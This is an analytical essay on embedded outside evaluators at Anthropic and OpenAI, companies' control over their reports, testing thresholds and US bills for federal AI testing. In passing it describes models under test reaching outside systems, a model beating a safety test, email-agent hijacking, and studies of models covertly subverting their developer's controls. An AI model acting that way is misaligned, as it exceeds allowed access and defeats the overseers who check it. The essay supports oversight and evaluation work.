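Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

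In October, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR company computers, office space and internal tools. The access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The article adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

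Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both kinds of examiner have access that lets them see a problem before it reaches the public. They differ in authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

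| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run, with a second study still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
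| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These plans describe subjects and access. Apollo's comes closest to a test method because it names four claims to check, including that strong evaluations and red teaming don't lead a model to subvert its developer's controls. To turn this into a repeatable adversarial test, Apollo would have to state an attack budget and define what counts as subversion. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run and adapt its experiments as it goes. That is a sensible way to look for unknown failures, but another team will find it hard to repeat.

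Critics say OpenAI has broken Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless it involves the company first. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

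OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Standards are indeed lacking, but that doesn't explain the narrow access, because Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier without a standard. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those commitments are easier to keep than Altman's promise because the accord is worded more loosely.

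### What a company can refuse

A company that can leave a voluntary arrangement is in a strong position to resist a demanding test. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said they worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Investigators rarely admit to such an influence. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

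Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve full reports. Anthropic published its more generous terms for METR ten days later, so public attention may have helped the evaluators.

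Evaluators with voluntary access can be blunt. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR said that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse in its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. The criticism may not have led to that access, but it clearly didn't end the relationship.

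A well-known nonprofit can take this risk more easily than a small firm that needs the next contract. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. The companies therefore have the most bargaining power over newer evaluators, which the field needs if it is to depend less on METR.

Testers may also design their methods around the access they already have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment, reviewing a single training run, is "less expansive" than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. If other developers copy the assignment, it could become normal practice simply because OpenAI offered it first.

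Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating publicly what they couldn't examine. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. A standard could go further by tying the access testers need to the claim a developer wants to make. For instance, a developer might have to let testers see every action an email agent takes before claiming that the agent resists hijacking. A developer that refused could commission a weaker test but couldn't make that claim.

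### Baselines and thresholds

Early results are hard to compare with one another or with later ones. CAISI and UK AISI scored the same jailbreak by different rules in 2024, and OpenAI's four evaluators are now studying different questions. Comparison gets harder as testers move from a single model to a whole product and then to several agents working together. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step introduces more sources of variation.

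Testers can still create a baseline afterwards if developers keep old versions available. An institute that adopts a new protocol in 2027 could run it on a model from 2025 and see how much of the change in the score comes from the protocol. This works only if the developer can restore the old filters and settings as well as the model.

Agreeing on a threshold is harder once everyone knows whose product would fail. If attackers can hijack one developer's email agent in 8% of cases and a rival's in 4%, the first developer has an obvious reason to oppose a limit of 5%, and the rival has one to support it. Before anyone has measured the agents, neither company knows whether a given limit would favor it.

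The accord is a partial counterexample. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, yet they signed a text that says their models should not do this. Companies will sometimes accept a rule that their products have recently broken, perhaps because public pressure makes it hard to refuse. But this rule was easy to accept because it contains no number and no penalty. The best time to agree on a numerical threshold, and the date from which it applies, is probably before testing begins on the next generation of models.

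OpenAI has proposed a federal system that would largely avoid the issue. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the company's June 2026 plan, finds that CAISI would have to test a model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline would protect companies from a slow agency, but because CAISI couldn't block a release, even a very bad result would have no automatic consequence.

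### Later companies and later governments

The first participants write rules that later companies may have to follow. The accord's six signatories intend to set standards together, but its wording covers everyone who trains or deploys the most advanced models. Crowell & Moring warn that meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A standard could also harm competition without a secret deal. If it requires a large permanent team to support outside testers, Google can afford that far more easily than a company with 50 employees.

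Someone has to go first, however, and the largest developers have the most experience of attacks on their products. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would address the cost by setting different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This would help small companies afford to comply but give them no say in what the rules contain. To give them a say, the signatories would need to publish drafts and answer comments from companies outside the group, as NIST does for much of its guidance.

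A change of government can also redirect the work. Trump revoked the order behind NIST's misuse guidance, and under his administration CAISI renegotiated its first agreements and stopped publishing most assessments of American models. Priorities could soon shift again. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026.

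Elections should be able to change a testing programme, because voters may want it changed, but the programme's technical work can remain usable if it is published. Any laboratory can still run the scenarios CAISI published for the AgentDojo test suite, whoever directs the centre. If CAISI had kept them in a confidential annex to an agreement, the next renegotiation could have ended their use.

### Remedies that need no new law

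Review dates would be the simplest addition to the existing agreements. The parties could promise to publish a first method within, say, six months and to revise it on a fixed schedule. The interval between revisions has to be short, because models can beat a new test sooner than its designers expect, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with UK AISI's Zero Energy network. Desai describes a new auditing service for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, a more realistic interval than the 36-month term of Google DeepMind's memorandum with the UK.

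Frequent revision makes results harder to compare unless each protocol has a version number. If a tester reports that an email agent scored 3% under version 2.1, a reader can look up that version's attack budget and scoring rule. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, opposes writing one testing method into law and prefers licensed verifiers that compete to improve their methods. Competition may well produce better tests, but customers will struggle to compare results if every verifier uses its own scale. Verifiers could add their own tests as long as they also run a common set of tests with a version number.

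Evaluators have already stated their terms for minimum access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best starting point for a standard, because it shows that a leading developer can accept most of these terms while protecting its customers' data. Six outsiders with employee-level access might be too many for a small developer, so the minimum level of access should depend on the company's size and the risk of its models.

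Published summaries would be the least burdensome option. They should at least cover the version tested, the access testers had, the attack budget and what the testers couldn't check. OpenAI's terms for Apollo show how a company can still weaken such summaries. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish its own conclusions but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

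### A legal basis for CAISI

These remedies depend on the voluntary agreements they are meant to improve. They also depend on CAISI, which exists only because the Commerce Department created it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. Several proposals besides Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would give federal testing a firmer basis.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | What it would add |
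|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, February 2026 | CAISI and NIST | Voluntary standards and a red-teaming capability at NIST |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | CAISI | Licences for outside auditors, and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A new under secretary of Commerce | Binding minimum requirements and licensed verifiers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | Compulsory adversarial testing |

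MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the first of these, which would keep testing voluntary. The Great American AI Act would increase CAISI's capacity more. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in a summary of the draft that CAISI could charge large developers fees and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale allows. The $100 million a year would be ten times CAISI's fiscal 2026 allocation.

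A law wouldn't necessarily make CAISI more independent. Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce would still appoint its director, and the White House could presumably still press it to keep results secret. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would have to require CAISI to publish summaries, with exceptions defined in the law.

The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). That is very short compared with the timelines of NIST's unfinished misuse guidance and the ISO project. An agency could probably write rules on records, access and conflicts of interest by then, since evaluators and companies have already drafted versions of them. It would be much less likely to settle how to score a jailbreak.

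The Energy Department bill goes furthest. It would require developers to take part, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day for refusing or for deploying a model without complying. Over a year, that would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 73% of it. The Great American AI Act's penalty of $1 million per violation would cost the same company 0.2% of its revenue for each violation. Under the Energy Department bill, a developer could no longer avoid a demanding test by refusing to take part. But the department's red team would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks it anticipates, and nobody has agreed how to measure that, so Congress would be creating a legal duty before there is a method for meeting it, as Europe did.

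None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in committee in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill that same month. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

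The new Senate may be more receptive. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, published a plan in October that would have NIST write standards and require developers to give qualified testers the access they need. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the plan also includes continuous testing by government and independent experts. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

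80,000 Hours therefore suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. This is the most realistic legal remedy for the next two years. Funding alone wouldn't oblige a developer to hand over a model, but it would let CAISI hire people to write a common protocol and test it on models that anyone can download, without needing a company's permission.
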